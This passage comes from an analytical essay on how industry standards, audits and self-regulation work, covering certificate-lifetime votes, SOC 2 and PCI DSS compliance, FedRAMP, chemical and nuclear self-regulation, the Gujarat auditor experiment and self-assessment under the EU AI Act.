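In 2019 Google proposed limiting certificates to about a year, with support from Apple and Let's Encrypt. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) explains that an authority could at that time rely on a check of a site for 825 days, then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a mistake could last for four and a half years. All seven browser makers and other software suppliers that voted supported the change, but it failed because only 11 of the 31 authorities that voted supported it, and it needed 21.

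Bailey (2019) wrote in *Ballot SC22* that Entrust opposed shorter certificate lifetimes because the proposers had provided no comprehensive security analysis. Of the 545 customers who replied to a DigiCert poll, 81 per cent were against the change. Seventy per cent used no automation to replace certificates, so shorter lifetimes meant more manual work and more risk of a site going down when someone forgot. Certificate authorities also had a commercial interest in keeping customers who paid for long-lived certificates and might otherwise switch to a free automated service.

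In February 2020 Apple announced that Safari would reject certificates issued from that September onward if they were valid for more than 398 days. Few websites could do without visitors who use iPhones, so certificate authorities had to comply. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the CA/Browser Forum added it to the Baseline Requirements that summer.

Apple's next proposal, in 2025, reduced the maximum certificate lifetime in stages to 47 days and the time an authority may reuse its check on a site's name to 10 days. The longest a mistaken check can remain in effect therefore falls from 796 days to 57. Twenty-five authorities voted for the proposal, five abstained and none opposed. Six of the supporters, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, had voted no in 2019.

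Automation had spread by then, and the four-year timetable gave customers time to prepare. But certificate authorities had learned in 2020 that winning a vote would not stop Apple. The unanimous result is therefore weak evidence that they had changed their minds about the benefits.

The two votes show that certificate authorities could not lock in a definition that browser makers wanted to change. They provide less evidence that shorter lifetimes made users safer. The ballot's argument that certificates become less accurate with age is sound, but nobody has shown how many impersonations the earlier cuts prevented. The limits also cover only website certificates, so they did not affect eMudhra's intermediate certificates.

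### Browser makers as unaccountable gatekeepers

Browser makers are vendors too. Google makes Chrome, the browser that carries about two-thirds of web traffic, and also runs some of the world's busiest websites and its own certificate authority. It decides whether Chrome trusts competing authorities, and a company that loses that trust cannot appeal to an independent body. Like the card networks in payment security, Google can shut out a firm that no court has found at fault.

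Google can also impose rules without a vote in the Forum. According to DigiCert, Chrome will allow each certificate authority only two active website roots from September 2027. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting ECDSA P-256 authority keys, a common type, on 15 March 2027, citing growing urgency about new attacks on encryption. Websites that depend on those keys got a little over three months to replace their certificates. Certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days, which makes such a change easier, but website owners still have to do the work by a deadline Google sets.

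At least four of the authorities that voted no in 2019 later lost Chrome's trust: Camerfirma, TrustCor, Entrust and Chunghwa Telecom. The public record does not suggest retaliation, though an authority might reasonably wonder whether it is safe to oppose a browser maker. Each removal followed documented failures or serious doubts about the company's conduct, and eMudhra had voted for shorter lifetimes both times. Its votes for stricter rules did not indicate how well it protected its keys.

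Several things restrain browser makers. They publish their reasons, which anyone can compare with the incident reports. Google lets companies override its decision on their own computers. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla run separate root stores, so an authority that Google removed unfairly might stay in the others, although few customers would buy a certificate that fails in Chrome. Authorities can also persuade Google to change its plans. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* credits their feedback with shaping the limit on how long a root may stay in the store.

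The strongest restraint on browser makers may be that they and their users mostly want the same thing from certificates. A browser maker earns little from a careless certificate authority and loses users' confidence if criminals can read users' messages. On other questions, the same companies' interests diverge from those of their users. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, added a Do Not Track setting to Chrome but never made its own websites obey the signal.

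The European Union has put one legal limit on this power. A 2024 revision of its electronic identity law requires browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities that European governments supervise, and to display the website owner's verified identity. Browser makers and hundreds of security researchers objected that this could force browsers to keep trusting an unsafe authority. Legislators added an exception that lets browsers take temporary precautions after a security breach, but the authority's government supervisor then decides whether those precautions can continue. The required identity display closely resembles one that browser makers abandoned after finding that users ignored it.

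## Cloud and payment security: questionnaires, registries and paid audits

A hospital can't use software to check whether a cloud provider screens its staff or tests its backups, and it can't easily inspect the provider directly. A large provider has thousands of customers, and letting each of them send inspectors into its data centres would be expensive and a security risk. Customers sent questionnaires instead. Providers answered the same questions in hundreds of slightly different forms, and buyers could not compare the answers.

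### The STAR registry

In 2011 the Cloud Security Alliance announced STAR, a public registry where providers could post their answers to a standard questionnaire. eWeek's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches Trust and Assurance Registry* reported that the aim was to speed up buyers' checks on providers.

A provider gets a Level 1 listing by answering about 250 questions with yes, no or not applicable. The questions follow the Cloud Security Alliance's own list of controls, which are safeguards such as encrypting stored data or removing former employees' access. The registry publishes the answers, and the provider must update them every year. No outside auditor takes part, and the Alliance describes Level 1 as "self-attestation of self-assessment".

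Since 2025, providers have been able to pay for an AI system to check whether their answers are complete and consistent, according to *CSA STAR*, a guide from the compliance vendor Copla. Like the program that Leon and colleagues ran on websites' privacy codes, the system can't detect false statements that are consistent with one another.

A Level 1 listing shows only that a provider answered the questions, and some of its answers may be "no". Buyers can read those answers for free, which is more than ISO/IEC 17050 offers them. But the registry also makes it easy for buyers to ask nothing further. TrustAtlas, an anonymous online guide, says many large buyers accept a published questionnaire in place of their own. A buyer that does this saves weeks of work but loses the chance to ask about its own risks.

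Level 2 requires an outside audit. The provider can add the Alliance's controls to an audit against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or to a SOC 2 audit. The value of a Level 2 listing therefore depends heavily on how well those audits work.

### What the client decides in a SOC 2 audit

SOC 2 is a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). American companies ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report so often that many start-ups need one before they can sell to a large customer.

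The company under audit makes most of the important choices. It picks and pays the auditor. It also sets the scope, so a firm with two products can have only one of them audited. Of the AICPA's five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), only security is compulsory. The company also writes its own controls. The AICPA's criteria require limits on who can use a system, but one company may promise to review its list of users every week and another every year. The auditor judges whether the controls are suitable and, in the more demanding "Type 2" report, tests whether they worked over several months.

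A careful buyer can still learn a lot from a SOC 2 report. A licensed accounting firm has to sign it, other accountants periodically review that firm's work, and a Type 2 report describes each test and any failures. Adding the STAR controls also limits the client's freedom to write its own controls. But companies usually share these reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't compare hundreds of them. A busy purchasing officer may also check only that a report exists.

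### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 a leak made such a comparison possible. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, and advertised its speed. An anonymous group of former customers, writing as DeepDelver (2026), accused the company in *Delve* of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that auditors approved without real checks. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights reported the group's claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors.

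Delve denied the allegations. According to Infinity Compliance, it said that it was not an auditor and had "never signed an audit report", and that independent auditors reviewed the evidence and issued the reports. The business magazine Inc. reported that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, and that several customers, including the software company Lovable, were moving to rival platforms.

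These remain allegations by anonymous accusers. Templates could explain much of the repeated text, because companies that rent the same cloud services often have similar controls. The more serious allegation is that conclusions were written before an auditor had seen the evidence, which templates would not explain.

Delve's defence also describes how SOC 2 divides responsibility. The software firm collects evidence, the auditor signs the report, and the client shows it to buyers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. The buyer has the clearest interest in a slower and stricter audit, but does not hire or pay the auditor.

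### The card companies' standard

Visa and Mastercard can stop a careless business from taking card payments, which no cloud buyer can do alone. Visa led the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004. Two years later it formed a council with Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB to maintain the standard. Because the rules mostly cost other businesses money, the card companies had less reason to keep them weak than the advertisers in the Do Not Track talks did.

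The PCI Security Standards Council says that it does not enforce compliance. Card companies require compliance from banks by contract, and the bank that handles a shop's card payments requires it from the shop in the same way. If a card company fines the bank, the bank can pass the cost on to the shop.

The checks a merchant faces depend on how many card transactions it handles. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) sets out levels that roughly match most card companies' rules. A merchant with more than six million transactions a year needs an on-site audit by an assessor the council has approved. One with fewer than a million can instead fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and have an outside company's software remotely scan its website for weaknesses every quarter.

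Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions (9 per cent) in the most thorough questionnaire for merchants. Most of the others concerned company policies and features that nobody can see from outside. The researchers also found no direct legal penalty for a false answer, although a merchant may be fined after a breach. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) cites an assessor who said that fines for non-compliance ran from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the merchant fixed the problem. A merchant that doesn't expect a breach or an audit has little reason to answer carefully.

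### A shop built to fail

To test the scans, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle find from outside. They hired six commercial scanning services, four of them approved by the council. After each scan, they fixed only what the service told them to fix and asked for another scan, until the shop passed.

| Price of the scanning service | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
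|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (two services using the same scanner) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Every service certified a shop that should have failed under the rules. Even the best one missed seven flaws that a merchant had to fix, including login pages that sent passwords without encryption. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the $2,995 service gave the same result as the $495 one and left more flaws in place than the $250 one.

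Some flaws are hard to find from outside, and the services sent tens of thousands of requests looking for them. But all six services found that the shop's database was open to the whole internet. The council's guidelines said that this should mean automatic failure, but only two services required a fix, and the other four passed the shop. One possible reason, according to Rahaman and colleagues, is that a strict scanning company may lose customers who are tired of failing.

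The researchers then ran a gentler scan of their own on 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They reported that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. However, they assumed without confirming that most of the sites had passed a scan, and a shop that handed the whole payment page to a specialist company had fewer requirements to meet. The most common serious flaw, on 63 per cent of sites, was loading programs from other companies' servers without checking that nobody had altered them. The researchers counted this under a general rule on secure coding, and a merchant might have disputed that. But 43 per cent of the sites had two or more disqualifying flaws, so at least that many would have failed even without this test.

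The council passed the paper to the companies that run its approval tests and told the researchers that it routinely warned or removed scanning services when their customers complained. Complaints are a weak safeguard because a merchant whose faulty shop passes the scan has no reason to complain.

### Gaps that remain under full compliance

Stevens and colleagues read three American standards line by line, looking for places where an organisation could still be insecure even if it followed them perfectly. The standards were version 3.2 of PCI DSS, the tax agency's rules for protecting tax data, and a standard for electricity networks.

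They found 46 problems in PCI DSS and rated eight of them high risk. The standard told merchants to hire people to attack their systems and report weaknesses, but set no deadline for fixing them. It applied its safeguards only to the part of a network that held card data, so an intruder could start from an unprotected computer elsewhere on the network. Two clauses discouraged certain optional protections, because merchants that had them faced extra audit checks while merchants without them automatically passed.

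An expert from one of the council's member organisations reviewed 20 of the 46 problems, including all eight high-risk ones. The expert confirmed 18 of these from experience and considered the other two plausible. This is only one person's judgement, but the expert had worked in the field for 18 years and had little obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a standard their work depended on.

The council responded fairly quickly, and Stevens and colleagues learned that the draft of version 4 already extended the safeguards to the whole network. The tax agency never replied to nine attempts to report 81 problems in its rules. The researchers judged the agency's government-written standard the weakest of the three, partly because it still required regular password changes, which encourage people to write their new passwords down. They judged the electricity standard the strongest. Its committee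 represents companies and municipalities, and federal law backs it with fines of up to $1 million a day.

A person who helped write the electricity standard told the researchers that companies could be fined for problems they had found and reported themselves. A company that looked harder for weaknesses could therefore pay more in fines than one that did the minimum.

### Passing once and staying compliant

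An annual audit can be accurate when it is done but soon go out of date. Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013. Two months later, criminals were stealing the details of 40 million payment cards from its systems.

The telecommunications company Verizon, which also sells PCI assessments, has tried to measure this. Its assessors visit clients some months before the annual audit and record whether every control is in place. Nearly all of these clients had passed a previous audit. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), 43.4 per cent were fully compliant at the interim check in 2020, but 14.3 per cent were in 2023.

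The fall looks dramatic, but the sample was small. Verizon's percentages for 2023 fit a group of just 63 organisations, nine of them fully compliant. Many were also busy preparing for version 4. And full compliance is an all-or-nothing measure. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company has 250 controls and each is working 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of them in place on a given day is

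0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

Verizon's other measure is less alarming. On average, 4.5 per cent of the required controls were missing in 2023, down from 7.7 per cent in 2019. The most neglected requirement was regular security testing, which only 47.6 per cent of organisations had fully in place. This is worrying because testing is how a company discovers that its other controls have stopped working.

Version 4 added 64 requirements, and merchants had until 31 March 2025 to meet the last of them, according to Verizon's *PCI DSS requirements for banks*. Merchants must now list and authorise the programs that run on their payment pages, which directly addresses the most common serious flaw that Rahaman and colleagues found. Verizon's figures stop before these rules took full effect, so they can't show whether the new version worked better.

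### FedRAMP

Since 2011 the US government has run FedRAMP, a programme that checks cloud services before federal agencies use them. The government sets the requirements and makes the final decision, so vendors can't simply define security to suit their products. But the cloud company hires and pays the outside assessor, as in a SOC 2 audit.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about its security. Two paid assessors had recommended the product even though they could not review it fully. ProPublica also examined Microsoft's use of engineers in China, supervised by American escorts, to help maintain Defense Department systems. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, its assessor, though not directly to federal officials. Kratos told ProPublica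 that its job was to determine whether "security controls are documented accurately", but did not answer when asked if its assessors had known that the unscreened workers could be foreign.

The agency that runs FedRAMP replied that the programme now has stronger oversight. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a new route called 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with evidence that software can read and check. A company no longer needs a federal agency to sponsor its application. The first trial drew 26 complete applications, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, and staff finished reviewing only 13 because demand was higher than expected. By September 2025 the programme had cleared its backlog under the old system and cut final reviews to less than 30 days (FedRAMP, 2025).

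FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was open to all cloud providers and that applications under the old system would end on 11 June 2027. The new rules have fewer security indicators and state them as outcomes, much like the performance standard for water pipes that Carnahan and Phelps preferred. They also cut the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

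Frequent automated checks could help with the problem Target had, since software can detect within hours that someone has switched off a control. They will help less with questions like who supervises foreign engineers. When FedRAMP announced the rules, it mentioned no change to who hires and pays the assessors, although pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more truthfully when a trial changed who hired and paid them, along with other incentives. Speed is also easier to measure than security, and nobody yet knows whether services approved through 20x suffer fewer breaches than those approved the old way.

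### Faults in the text and faults in the checking

These failures can be classified by whether a firm that did everything the standard required would still have had the problem. If a hospital buys a product that its supplier left out of a SOC 2 audit, the standard is at fault, because the AICPA's rules let the supplier choose what to include. The missing repair deadline in PCI DSS was also a fault in the standard. The open database was a failure of checking, because under the existing guidelines the shop should have failed, and four scanning services ignored them. The accusations against Delve's auditors, if true, also concern checking, since the AICPA already requires auditors to gather enough evidence for their conclusions. GCC High was approved even though the government had written the requirements and its own reviewers had seen the problems.

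Faults in the standard's text have been easier to correct, at least in card payments, where the council could change a clause once somebody pointed out the problem. Better wording doesn't deter an assessor who profits from being lenient. The council already tests scanning services before approving them, but companies that know they are being tested can prepare. The council could also pose as an ordinary customer with a faulty shop, as Rahaman and colleagues did. Buying a year's service from all 97 scanning companies on the approved list in April 2019, even at the highest price the researchers were quoted, would have cost about $290,000, plus the cost of staff to run the tests.

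## What studies of other industries found about self-regulation

The best evidence on whether an industry's own rules change behaviour comes from American chemical plants and from factories in western India. Governments make many factories report their pollution, and outsiders can measure it, so researchers can compare firms that adopted a standard with similar firms that did not. Few technology standards leave a record that allows this comparison.

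### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to take part. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

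The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified what companies had to organise but not how much pollution they had to cut, so a company could in principle satisfy the pollution code by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled no company for poor performance.

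King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that plants must report to the federal government and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

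Firms with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large and well-known firms. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not greatly reduce emissions, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

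The study also allows a more favourable interpretation of the programme. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's value.

Such comparisons can also mislead if firms join because they find pollution hard to control and want help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for influences on a firm's decision to join that did not directly affect the plant they studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing in Louisiana had changed.

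They applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals about four years of reductions. The exact figure is uncertain, as an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, using 2,735 plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in some. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

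The same researchers found a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) compared members' and non-members' plants in a sample of 2,963 over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

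One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A voluntary code may work better when it helps firms avoid losses they would bear themselves.

### Certification without a measurable effect

In 2002 the association announced that members would need certification from outside auditors. When The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's research, a defender of the programme cited its new management system and third-party checks. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

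Later studies give little support to that view. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants and found no detectable effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities. It also found no significant effect, though accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest effect.

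To be certified, a company needed a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not have to meet a particular level of emissions. Government rules also came to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002, according to an early draft of Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). Auditors may have been certifying practices that most plants already had to follow.

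### The Gujarat auditor experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported what they found, which the certification studies did not test. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, as in a SOC 2 audit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

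The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
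4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, which is low enough to be legal but not so low as to seem implausible.

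| | Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | Engineers' particle readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so better auditors volunteering for the new system cannot explain the result.

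Honest reports also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk of penalties if reports were accurate. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. The new system raised the safety baseline, but in this case a government set the limits and imposed the penalties.

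The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They also could not say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because an auditor can collect a higher fee and still invent the readings if there are no back-checks, and a randomly assigned auditor may still skip the sampling if the fee doesn't cover the work.

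Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, so fees could still be too low to pay for proper tests, as they were under the old system. The rules also do not require audit reports to be published, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out.

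### Inspection and self-policing

Regulators sometimes encourage firms to find and report their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when firms keep a promise to do so. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

Facilities that promised to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties. A firm that signs up to escape a penalty may do as little as possible once the threat has passed. Regular inspections give it a continuing reason to act.

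Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate. This seriously weakens the case for relying on voluntary standards to improve the worst performers. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

### Nuclear operators and their shared fate

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest case in favour of industry self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators founded INPO later that year because they feared that another accident at any plant could end the industry. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

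INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who can recognize a badly run control room. The institute rates each plant, and chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires operators to belong to INPO, and a poor rating can raise their premiums.

Operators also know that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut them down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. No comparable regulator backed the chemical association's codes, and antitrust law limited the penalties the association could impose on its members. A government agency also oversees FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, which has been proposed as a model for AI.

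Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His case is persuasive but does not measure the institute's effect. Almost every operator joined at the same time, which left no comparison group, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The industry was also unusually well suited to self-regulation. It had few operators, and because regulation limited competition between them, an operator lost little by helping another run its plant safely.

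### Self-regulation to avoid a law

Even an improvement that pays for itself may not spread without outside pressure. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a project by Dow and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The project cut toxic emissions by 37 per cent and saved $5.6 million a year. The environmental group then invited 65 other firms to try something similar, and none accepted.

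John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) why firms may do more than the law demands. Organising and lobbying for a new law is expensive for the citizens who want it. If firms voluntarily clean up enough, the remaining benefit of a law is no longer worth the cost of the campaign.

Suppose that residents gain $1 million from each tonne of pollution that factories cut. They could win a law requiring a cut of 100 tonnes, but the campaign would cost them $30 million, so the law is worth $70 million to them. If the factories cut 70 tonnes voluntarily before the campaign starts, the residents are just as well off without the law. The factories avoid the cost of cutting the other 30 tonnes, and nobody spends money on a campaign.

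The factories need to cut only 10 tonnes if the campaign would cost $90 million, and nothing if it would cost more than $100 million. The harder it is for the public to organise, the less firms have to cut. The three economists found some support for this in American data, where toxic emissions fell faster in states with more members of conservation groups, though those states may have differed in other ways.

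The public loses if it cannot check whether firms deliver what they offered. Residents who drop their campaign in return for a 70-tonne cut and get only 20 tonnes are $50 million worse off than if they had pursued the law. People outside the bargain can lose even when firms keep their word. A downwind town that has no part in the campaign, but also benefits by $1 million per tonne, gains $70 million instead of $100 million.

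Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Michael Givel, who analysed confidential industry documents and argued that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The motive is plausible, but legal coverage grew from 13 to 75 per cent, so the programme did not stop new rules for long. It may still have delayed or weakened some of them.

### What carries over to software

The findings on membership apply most directly. Careless firms can join a voluntary programme for software as easily as dirty firms joined Responsible Care, and Edelman found a similar pattern among websites with privacy seals. King and Lenox also warn that a shared code can make firms look alike to outsiders and let a careless member cite the code in its defence after an accident. A hospital should therefore give little weight to a vendor's membership of a safety alliance unless the alliance checks its members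 and acts on the results.

A standards body could also copy much of the Gujarat system. It could assign assessors to vendors, pay the assessors from a common fund and have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests. The second team would need the same version and settings of the software, because an update between the two tests could make an honest assessor look careless. Tests of AI agents need more repetition, since the same instruction may lead to different actions on different runs.

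Repeating a test shows only whether the first assessor reported the result honestly. In Gujarat, the engineers measured soot, which was the harm the regulator wanted to reduce. Software security is harder to test because attackers adapt, so a product can pass every test and still fail against a new method of attack.

Measuring harm directly is harder still. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with extensive public reporting, and wrote that a similar study would be almost impossible in many others. Companies may not notice a software breach, or may keep it secret. A good standard could even make the companies that follow it look worse, because firms that monitor their systems carefully discover more breaches.

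Serious failures are also fairly rare at any one company. If 1 per cent of a product's customers suffered a serious breach each year and a new standard halved that rate, researchers would need a year's data on about 4,700 customers with the standard and 4,700 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Duflo and colleagues could work with 473 factories because every factory pollutes and the engineers could measure how much.

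INPO's conditions are the least likely to carry over to ordinary software. Thousands of competing firms sell it, and a breach at one can send customers to its rivals, so vendors have less reason to protect one another's reputations. Randomly assigning auditors would also fail if vendors could leave the scheme. Gujarat's High Court had made the audits compulsory, so factories there could not legally refuse their assigned auditors.

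## How law gives force to private standards and self-declarations

Few private standards are backed by a court order, as Gujarat's audits were, but legislators can give them legal force in other ways. Many American states adopted the boiler and electrical codes outright. In newer markets, legislators more often leave a standard voluntary but give a legal advantage to firms that follow it. They can also punish firms that falsely claim to follow it.

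### From essential requirements to the CE mark

Since 1985, EU legislators have written only "essential requirements" into many product laws and left the technical details to standards. A law might require that a machine not injure its operator, and a standard might then specify how far the guard must be from the blade.

The European Commission asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies to write the standard. If the Commission finds that the standard meets the law's aims, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A manufacturer that follows this "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may use another method, but it must then prove that the method satisfies the law. Proving this is expensive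 and uncertain, so a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid.

Next comes the assessment, which the manufacturer can do alone for many products. Riskier products need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national government. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. On most products the mark is the manufacturer's own claim, although it looks like official approval. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can demand the evidence behind a declaration or order a recall.

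The EU Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law because they have such strong legal effects. It first held this in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it added that the public interest requires the European Commission to disclose such standards on request. The Commission interprets this duty narrowly, arguing that the public has no comparable right to see drafts and committee minutes because they have no legal effect. This makes it hard for citizens to find out who argued for the rules in a standard.

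### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses the same procedure. Legislators chose this procedure over approval by a public authority (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software used in eight areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and policing. Article 43 determines who assesses these systems.

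| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent rules from the Commission; otherwise a notified body |
| Systems in the other seven areas | The provider |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires |

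Providers that assess their own AI systems follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the EU AI Act. They check that their quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows the AI system does too, and that their design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. The provider of software that ranks job applicants for a hospital, for example, can do all of this without outside review. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial.

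The provider also makes the initial decision about whether its product is high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40 per cent could not be conclusively classified. It gives the example of an AI agent that trains a company's employees, which may or may not count as vocational education. If the provider decides in such a case that its product is not high-risk, it avoids most of the Act's requirements.

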